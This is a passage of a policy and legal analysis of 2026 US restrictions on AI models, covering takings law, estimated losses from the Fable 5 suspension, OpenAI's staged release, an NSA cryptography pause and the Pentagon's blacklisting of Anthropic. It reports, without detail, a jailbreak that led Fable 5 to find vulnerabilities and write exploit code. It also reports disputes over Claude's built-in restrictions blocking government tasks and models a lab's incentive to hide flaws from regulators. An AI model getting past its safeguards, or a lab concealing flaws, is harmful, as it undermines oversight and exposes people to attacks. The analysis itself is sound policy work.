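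The same method could produce a figure for an AI model that has never been on sale, since a lab knows roughly what it spent on training. But cost is a poor guide to commercial value. A lab that spent $500 million on a disappointing model would have a larger claim than one that spent $50 million on an excellent one. And if labs expected the government to refund the cost of any model too dangerous to release, they would have less reason to avoid building one. The nuclear awards largely avoided this problem because they also depended on the invention's usefulness, although officials had to judge usefulness themselves.

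### When a restriction counts as a taking

A lab without a claim under either law might seek payment under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". In 1980 the Committee asked whether secrecy orders come under eminent domain, the power to take property in return for payment, or the police power, which lets governments regulate harmful activities and usually requires no payment.

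Two Supreme Court cases about wartime mines show the difference between taking property and restricting its use. The government took over a coal mine during the Second World War to prevent a strike, and in 1951 the Court made it pay for losses it had caused. The government also ordered gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to more urgent work. In 1958 the Court ruled that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had stopped them from using their mines without taking the mines.

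For most restrictions, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about building an office tower above a New York railway station:

- how much money the owner loses
- how far the restriction upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested
- whether the government's action resembles a seizure or an ordinary regulation for the common good

Courts have no formula for weighing these factors. A lab could argue that it spent heavily on a model it expected to sell, and that a delay of a few months destroyed much of the model's value. The government could reply that the lab still owns the model and has other products, that any company in such a closely watched field should expect restrictions, and that preventing a disaster is the most ordinary reason to regulate. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not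 automatically a taking. The lab's best argument may be that a model loses value during a ban much faster than land does.

A lab must also show that the government took something it owned. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so a lab probably has a property right in its weights. A right to sell in a particular market is much weaker. The Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, and courts have since relied on this idea to reject claims over trade restrictions. In 1988 a federal appeals court also denied compensation to the owners of a South Carolina nuclear fuel reprocessing plant that the government had kept from operating because it feared the spread of nuclear weapons.

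A lab that sued over a release restriction would therefore probably lose, though it would have a better case against a long ban on a finished model than against a short delay. Its case would be even weaker if it had agreed to a request, such as the one to pause cryptography research in 2026, because the government could say the lab was free to refuse. Its claim would be strongest if officials demanded a copy of the weights for their own use.

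### Valuing a model that nobody has bought

A frontier lab would usually have much better evidence of its losses than Constant or Linick, because it has paying customers and a record of earlier releases. It would be hard to separate the losses caused by the delay from what would have happened anyway.

Suppose a lab's last two releases raised its revenue by $3 million and $9 million a day, and the lab keeps half of any extra revenue after paying for computing power. The government then delays its next model by 60 days. Judging by those releases, the delay costs the lab between $90 million and $270 million in profit. This estimate starts from the revenue a new model adds rather than the lab's total revenue, because most customers will keep paying for older models during the delay.

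Signed orders would raise the bottom of that range. If customers had agreed to pay an extra $4 million a day for the new model and cancelled because of the delay, the lab could show a loss of at least $120 million. These contracts would show a willing buyer and a reason for the lost sale, which were missing in both Constant's and Linick's cases. But a court should look closely at orders signed after the lab learned that a restriction was likely, and at any that customers could cancel for free.

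Actual sales would be better evidence still. If the government suspends a model that is already on sale, as happened to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the lab has at least a few days of sales figures. Ten days at an extra $6 million a day would suggest a loss of about $180 million over the next 60. Even this estimate could be wrong, because some early customers are only curious, while large companies may take months to sign. Sales after the suspension would help show which customers had waited and which had left for good.

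A court would still need to decide what the lab and its rivals would have done without the order. If the lab would have spent 30 of the 60 days on safety tests anyway, the government caused only half the delay. If a competitor released an equally good model on day 20, the lab would have earned less from then on even without the order. Plans and test schedules the lab wrote before the order would be the best evidence of what it would have done, since it would have had no claim in mind at the time.

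The government could also let a few vetted customers use the model during the restriction. Their purchases would show whether anyone wanted it, much as the federal agencies' refusals did in Constant's case. They wouldn't be typical customers, so their spending would be a poor guide to the whole market. But if even they wouldn't pay more for the new model than for the old one, a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars would be hard to believe.

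## Release restrictions on AI models in 2026, imposed without payment

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models three days after launch. Later that month officials asked OpenAI to stagger a model's release. They also set up a review process for new models, and in the autumn they reportedly asked several labs to pause research on breaking encryption. The government does not appear to have paid for any of this.

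### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

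On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied in the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

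The government's concern was a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Commerce gave no details in its letter, so Anthropic had to infer the reason from conversations with officials and from a report it believed they had relied on.

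Anthropic complied but objected, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. When it later tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, and the government has not published its side. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, blamed Anthropic, saying it had "refused to fix" the jailbreak and that the matter was "easily resolved", according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

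Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which annoys paying customers. On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company no longer needed a licence (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

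Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic promised the government:

- earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them
- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- research teams for shared priorities, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing
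- help in writing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

So any payment went from the lab to the state. Some of it was probably not new, because Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. But computing power is one of a lab's largest expenses, and the government pays for reserved capacity in other industries.

### A disputed use of export law

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The regulations let the department tell a single company, confidentially and without warning, that it now needs a licence for something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet applied the order to foreign nationals of every country. Commerce also cited a law that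 allows interim controls on emerging technology.

It isn't clear that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, a company makes a "deemed export" only if it releases the controlled technology itself to a foreigner inside the United States. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

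The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. However, a similar case in the regulations goes against the government. Sharing a finished program with a foreigner isn't treated as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with effort, work backwards from the program to its source code.

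Legion LegalTech, an American company and Anthropic customer that builds software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that it could never regain the lost ground in such a fast-moving field. Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

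Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court has decided whether the order was lawful. Commerce could send another such letter, and the lab that received it would have no ruling to rely on.

Nobody seems to have asked for compensation. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic thanked the administration for resolving the matter quickly and did not mention money in its public statements. Anthropic would have found it hard to win a claim that the government had taken its property, for the reasons given in the section on secrecy orders, and suing the department that controls its licences would have been risky.

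### What the suspension cost Anthropic

Anthropic has not published the size of its loss, but a rough estimate can be made from revenue figures in the press and five assumptions.

The first is Anthropic's revenue in June. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) gives Financial Times figures for annualised revenue (roughly one month's revenue times twelve) of $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. The midpoint is $56 billion, or about $153 million a day.

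The next figure is Fable 5's share of that revenue. Ramp, which issues business credit cards, found that Fable 5 made up 8.0 percent of its customers' spending on Anthropic models in July. The models Ramp lists account for only 63 percent of that spending, so if the rest divides the same way, the true share is about 12.7 percent. The share may have been lower in June because customers had just started using the model, so the low case assumes 4 percent.

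Anthropic kept some of the revenue because customers could switch to its older Opus models. Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a piece of a word), and Opus cost $25. Anthropic lost half of its Fable 5 revenue if every customer did the same work on Opus, and all of it if they all took the work to a competitor or abandoned it.

The suspension lasted about 18 days. The last assumption, used earlier for a hypothetical lab, is that Anthropic keeps half of any extra revenue after paying for computing power.

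| Case | Annualised revenue | Fable 5's share | Part of that lost | Lost revenue | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $47 billion | 4% | half | $46 million | $23 million |
| Middle | $56 billion | 8% | half | $110 million | $55 million |
| High | $65 billion | 12.7% | all | $407 million | $204 million |

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The middle estimate is about 1 percent of that, and the high estimate is less than 4 percent.

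The high case, a loss of $407 million, looks too high. Losing $1 billion of annualised revenue for 18 days costs about $49 million, so a $407 million loss would mean that Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $8 billion below where it would otherwise have been. It was growing by about $9 billion a month, so growth would have almost stopped. The Financial Times reported slower growth in June, according to Webull's *Anthropic's IPO*, but a slowdown could have other causes. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, left its prediction for Anthropic's revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion after the ban, because Anthropic's fastest-growing product, Claude Code, ran on models that the ban didn't cover.

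The estimate leaves out customers who never came back, whose lost business could exceed everything in the table. Permanently losing customers worth 0.5 percent of its revenue would cost Anthropic $280 million a year, more than twice the middle estimate of lost sales. The jump to $65 billion in July suggests that few large customers left, though some may have signed smaller contracts than they had planned. The estimate also omits the staff time, the computing power promised to the government, and the losses suffered by customers such as Legion, which don't appear in Anthropic's accounts.

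The order also worried investors, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. FutureSearch kept its central forecast of the company's market value at about $1.1 trillion but lowered the bottom of its range from $750 billion to $627 billion. Most of that fear faded when Commerce lifted the order, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. In its prospectus, the company still warned that it could lose revenue and customers because of government actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

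### OpenAI's staggered release

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about a government request to release the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came out of talks with two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Stan described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

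This was a request, and OpenAI agreed to it. Two days later the company confirmed that GPT-5.6 would go first to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. Refusal must have looked risky to OpenAI, because Anthropic had lost its best model overnight that month under the same administration.

The delay may have cost OpenAI more per day than the suspension cost Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July. By late August, the company's annualised revenue had risen 35 percent since the start of the quarter, to just over $40 billion, and the Financial Times credited the new model. The increase was about $10.4 billion a year, or $28 million a day. If the model caused the whole increase, and revenue would have risen by that amount as soon as the model was released, each week of delay cost up to $200 million in sales,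 or $100 million in profit on the same profit assumption as before.

The real figure is probably well below that. Revenue builds up over weeks as customers switch, the preview customers presumably paid, and OpenAI might have chosen a staged release anyway. A delay before launch is also less disruptive than a recall, because no customer has yet built a product on the model. OpenAI seems to have received nothing in return, except perhaps a smaller chance that what happened to Anthropic would happen to it.

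### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. The order set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software vulnerabilities, and called for a "voluntary framework" under which labs would let the government examine frontier models. It expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, pointed out that the order couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing, because it cited no statute that would allow it.

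Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who may read it, and whether participating labs may still share models with foreign governments. This makes it hard for small labs that have not seen the framework to plan releases around it.

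Critics on the left and right call the result licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the framework as voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, made the same argument in June and cited the Fable 5 order and the GPT-5.6 request as proof.

Later reports support the earlier accounts. In July, CNBC's sources said the government now had to approve the companies on Anthropic's Glasswing list and a similar OpenAI list (recounted in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The labs had previously chosen these partners themselves, but the White House said participation was voluntary. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the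 arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The report did not name the models, so outsiders cannot estimate what those decisions cost.

A lab that takes part spends staff time, gives the government early access to its model and gives up some control over its launch date. In return it gets free testing by government experts, who may know about threats that the lab doesn't. The lab might also hope for protection from a later ban, but Commerce suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, even though the US government had helped to test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

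### The request to pause cryptography research

The latest episode concerns research rather than a product. In the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google began telling the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main code-breaking agency, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the labs had not broken commonly used encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

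The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, the New York Times reported on 3 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) dates the request to several weeks earlier. VandeHei also reported a request to pause but could not establish whether every lab had complied.

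On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings but announced no pause. On 7 December *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the NSA was considering limits. By 8 December the agency was disputing the reports and denying that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

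If there was a request, it probably cost the labs little in sales, because nobody buys an unpublished attack on a cipher. The labs would instead lose scientific credit and have idle researchers, and mathematics more generally might progress more slowly. The NSA did give the labs something they wanted by publicly warning organisations to upgrade their encryption sooner than even the companies had expected. A faster upgrade makes the labs' findings less dangerous, and all three labs welcomed it. But it benefits everyone who uses the internet, including labs that gave up nothing, so it isn't really payment.

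### Should the state pay to stop a hazard?

Governments don't normally pay a company to stop doing something dangerous. When a regulator finds a fault in a car, it can order a recall at the manufacturer's expense. By this reasoning, a lab that releases a model with weak safeguards has created the danger, and paying it to withdraw the model would reward carelessness.

Anthropic responded to the order within three weeks with a classifier that blocked the jailbreak almost completely, which somewhat supports Sacks's claim that the problem was fixable. The classifier also blocks many harmless requests. Without the order, Anthropic might still have built a similar one, but perhaps more slowly, and perhaps one that blocked fewer harmless requests.

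This argument depends on a real hazard that the company caused. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have used any of half a dozen other models to do what Fable 5 did, so removing Fable 5 protected nobody. The order also blocked ordinary work, which is what most customers wanted the model for. The government offered no way to keep serving them except by checking their nationality.

Payment might make officials more careful in such cases. The suspension cost Commerce almost nothing, so the department had little financial reason to check first whether other models had the same flaw. A $55 million bill might have led it to spend a weekend running the tests that Anthropic ran later. However, the same bill could make officials hesitate when a model is dangerous, and a delay of a few days could then cost far more than $55 million.

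Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and didn't ask for money. It asked for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly criticised the order as arbitrary and after the fact, and added that the government's motives were hard to judge because of its existing quarrel with Anthropic, which began at the Pentagon. Clear rules would have reduced Anthropic's loss by letting it fix the problem before launch or plan for a delay. They would also cost the government much less than compensation.

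### Whether labs will disclose less

More worryingly, unpaid and unpredictable restrictions could discourage labs from reporting safety problems. The government learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from a report by researchers at Amazon. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so the suspension cost it some business too. A company in that position might hesitate to report the next jailbreak.

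A lab that finds a flaw in its own model faces a similar choice. Suppose that reporting the flaw carries a chance p of a suspension that costs C. If the lab hides the flaw, officials may learn of it anyway, with a chance r, and then the lab suffers the suspension plus an extra penalty P for hiding it. A lab that thinks only about money will report the flaw if

pC < r(C + P)

If C is $55 million (the middle estimate of Anthropic's lost profit), p is 10 percent and r is 5 percent, reporting the flaw has an expected cost of $5.5 million. Hiding it has a lower expected cost unless P is more than $55 million.

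If the government compensated labs for suspensions that follow their own reports, the left side would fall to zero, and honesty would cost a lab less than concealment whenever there was a real chance of being caught. The government could also lower p by publishing the level of danger at which it will act, raise r by testing models itself, or raise P by punishing concealment. Anthropic has proposed something like a published threshold. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Fable 5 jailbreak would probably have scored low on the first measure.

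There is no public evidence so far that labs have begun to disclose less, and the limited evidence available suggests they are disclosing more. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and opened a programme for outside researchers to report them. Three labs also told the NSA about their progress on encryption and kept the government informed for months.

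Neither is a very good test. Anthropic made its promises while it was trying to get its models back. The cryptography findings were not flaws in a product on sale, so the labs risked much less by reporting them, and withholding a discovery that could undermine online banking would have been reckless for any company. A better test would be whether labs now report jailbreaks in their own models as quickly as they did before June 2026, but neither the labs nor the government appears to have published that data.

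## Pentagon AI contracts and what they do to a lab's independence

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. The following March it declared the company a supply-chain risk, after they failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. The dispute is the best evidence so far of what can happen when a frontier lab with a government contract refuses a government demand.

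### What makes a refusal affordable

A lab is independent if it can withstand the consequences of refusing a government demand, publishing findings that officials dislike and keeping its own safety rules. Most labs can formally refuse, but whether a lab can do so in practice depends on what officials can take away and how much other income it has.

As a lab gains private customers, government threats to cancel its contracts have less force. Suppose two labs each sell the government $400 million of AI services a year, but one has total revenue of $1 billion and the other $40 billion. If officials threatened to cancel both contracts unless the labs dropped a safety rule, the smaller lab would stand to lose 40 percent of its revenue and would probably have to give in. The larger lab would stand to lose 1 percent, which it could survive without much trouble.

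A lab can bargain if the military has no good substitute for its model, because cancelling the contract would hurt the military as well. If several labs sell similar models, officials can replace the one that refuses, so a lab's independence depends partly on what its competitors will accept.

Officials may never need to make the threat, because a lab that expects it might quietly drop a rule or leave a finding unpublished, and outsiders would not find out. Public quarrels like Anthropic's are therefore likely to involve labs that can withstand them, and may be poor evidence of how weaker labs behave.

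### The agreements of 2025

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each allows the government to spend up to $200 million but doesn't oblige it to spend that much. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement, it had committed just under $2 million, about 1 percent of the maximum. Neither the Pentagon nor the labs appear to have published how much has been paid since.

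Even the contracts' maximum values are small relative to the labs' revenue. If Anthropic had received its full $200 million evenly over two years, each year's payment would have been about 0.2 percent of its annualised revenue in May 2026. The share would have been larger in 2025, when the company was much smaller. For OpenAI, receiving $200 million in a single year would be 0.5 percent of its annualised revenue in August 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, so the money hardly matters to Google.

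xAI is harder to place because it now belongs to SpaceX, the rocket company, which does a great deal of business with the Pentagon and NASA. In a quarrel over AI, SpaceX could fear for its launch contracts, which are worth far more than xAI's agreement.

The best-documented terms are Anthropic's, because a judge examined them. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the military used Claude under a looser policy than ordinary customers did. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a human decision. The Pentagon worked under these limits for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18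 months of vetting.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for how much AI could reveal about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language.

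Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and the Pentagon's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both dangerous and indispensable.

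Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, judged the legal position uncertain. The government could fairly argue that Claude without the contractual limits was the same product on different terms, which the act's broad powers of compulsion might cover. It would have had a weaker case for forcing Anthropic to retrain the model, because a retrained model looks more like a new product. But Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour.

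Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, called the company hostile and the risk unacceptable. The next morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

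### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's reply

The Pentagon's first argument is that elected leaders should decide how the military fights, because they answer to voters for a lawful operation and a software supplier does not. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Even if Anthropic always agreed, a commander could hardly plan an operation that depended on that call.

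The Pentagon also worried about the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles the company chose, and admits to building in restrictions. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that these restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. It added that a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed. Even thorough testing cannot fully show how a model will behave. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Officials feared that a company with strong moral objections might quietly alter a later version. They argued that not buying Claude would not have solved this, because Anthropic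 could still reach military systems as a subcontractor.

Anthropic replied that its limits were open and purely contractual. It could not see the military's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested every new version before use. The government produced no contrary evidence, and by the summer it had stopped relying on its warning that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation.

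Anthropic also responded to the specific incidents. One of the blocked tasks came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's role in the overseas operation, and had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Anthropic argued that the real reason for the designation was that it had aired the disagreement in public. Michael's memo gives this some support, since it said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

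The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another company, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do so. The argument also partly supports keeping Claude out of contractors' work on military systems. But it doesn't justify stopping a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounting. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that part of the order.

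### How both rulings can stand

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of a 2018 law on the security of government technology purchases. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under section 4713, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one on the other side of the country.

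In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the February orders on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that officials had retaliated against the company for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that stubbornness over a contract did not make Anthropic an "adversary" likely to commit sabotage, and she found no evidence that the Pentagon had considered milder measures.

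The Washington court declined to suspend the section 4713 designation in April. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by a 2–1 vote. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk, and had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and given it a fair chance to contest them.

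Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Constantin (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), she read the law as covering sabotage and similar manipulation, mainly by hostile states, and not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

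Both rulings can stand because the two laws are worded differently and the courts reviewed different actions. Section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" might do to a system, while section 4713 concerns what "any person" might do, so the same conduct can fall under section 4713 but not section 3252. Lin's ruling covers Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, neither of which the Washington court upheld. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but civilian agencies can still choose Claude, and contractors can still use it in work for other customers.

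The rulings conflict on motive. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while Katsas found that they excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term they considered essential. Anthropic used this conflict on 13 October when it asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

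The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favourable to the executive. That record is encouraging for Anthropic, but three cases are a small sample.

### What the other labs accepted

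According to Rozenshtein, other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by late February, and xAI had also agreed for classified work. Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the Pentagon's many other suppliers had ever raised the concerns Anthropic had. OpenAI announced a new deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. His comment is weak evidence about the deal because he was describing a competitor that was taking Anthropic's place. Outsiders would need to see the whole contract to judge it. A lab that accepts "all lawful uses" may believe that the law is strict enough or that it can limit misuse through the model's own safeguards, or it may just want the contract.

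Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting the company against the Pentagon. In the California case, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. If they are right, the designation has already made other labs less willing to publish unwelcome findings, although nobody can measure how much research has gone unpublished as a result.

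The government has since tightened its terms for all suppliers. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June required them to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. This addresses the military's reasonable fear of losing a tool during an operation, but it could also delay a lab from fixing a dangerous flaw it finds in a deployed model.

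The Pentagon needed Anthropic less than the lab might have hoped. By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Having several suppliers is sensible for a military, but it gives each one less power to refuse.

### Why a limit on government revenue isn't enough

Limiting the share of a lab's revenue that comes from the government, as the reserve fleet's 60/40 rule did for airlines, may not be enough to protect its independence. Anthropic would easily have met such a limit, since the July 2025 agreement accounted for at most about 0.2 percent of its revenue. Yet it told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least twenty times the agreement's yearly ceiling.

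Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit and assumed the measures would take full effect, so it may be too high. Still, more than a hundred businesses contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Government lawyers later described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that they told the court military contractors could still use Claude for other customers, or as a general tool for writing military software. A contractor who had read only Hegseth's post could not have known this. Caution also goes further than the law requires. After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome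 suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

A useful measure of dependence therefore has to include revenue from private customers that the government can influence. Suppose a lab has $40 billion in revenue, of which $100 million comes from the government and $4 billion from companies that also hold military contracts. If officials cancel the lab's own contract, it loses 0.25 percent of its revenue. If it also loses half of the $4 billion, the total loss is $2.1 billion, or more than 5 percent. A cap on government revenue would count only the $100 million.

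Turning down government money wouldn't protect the $4 billion either. Pfizer kept officials out of its vaccine research by refusing development funds, but nobody was threatening its business with other customers. A lab without a Pentagon contract could still have its models excluded from contractors' work, although it would have fewer occasions to quarrel with the Pentagon.

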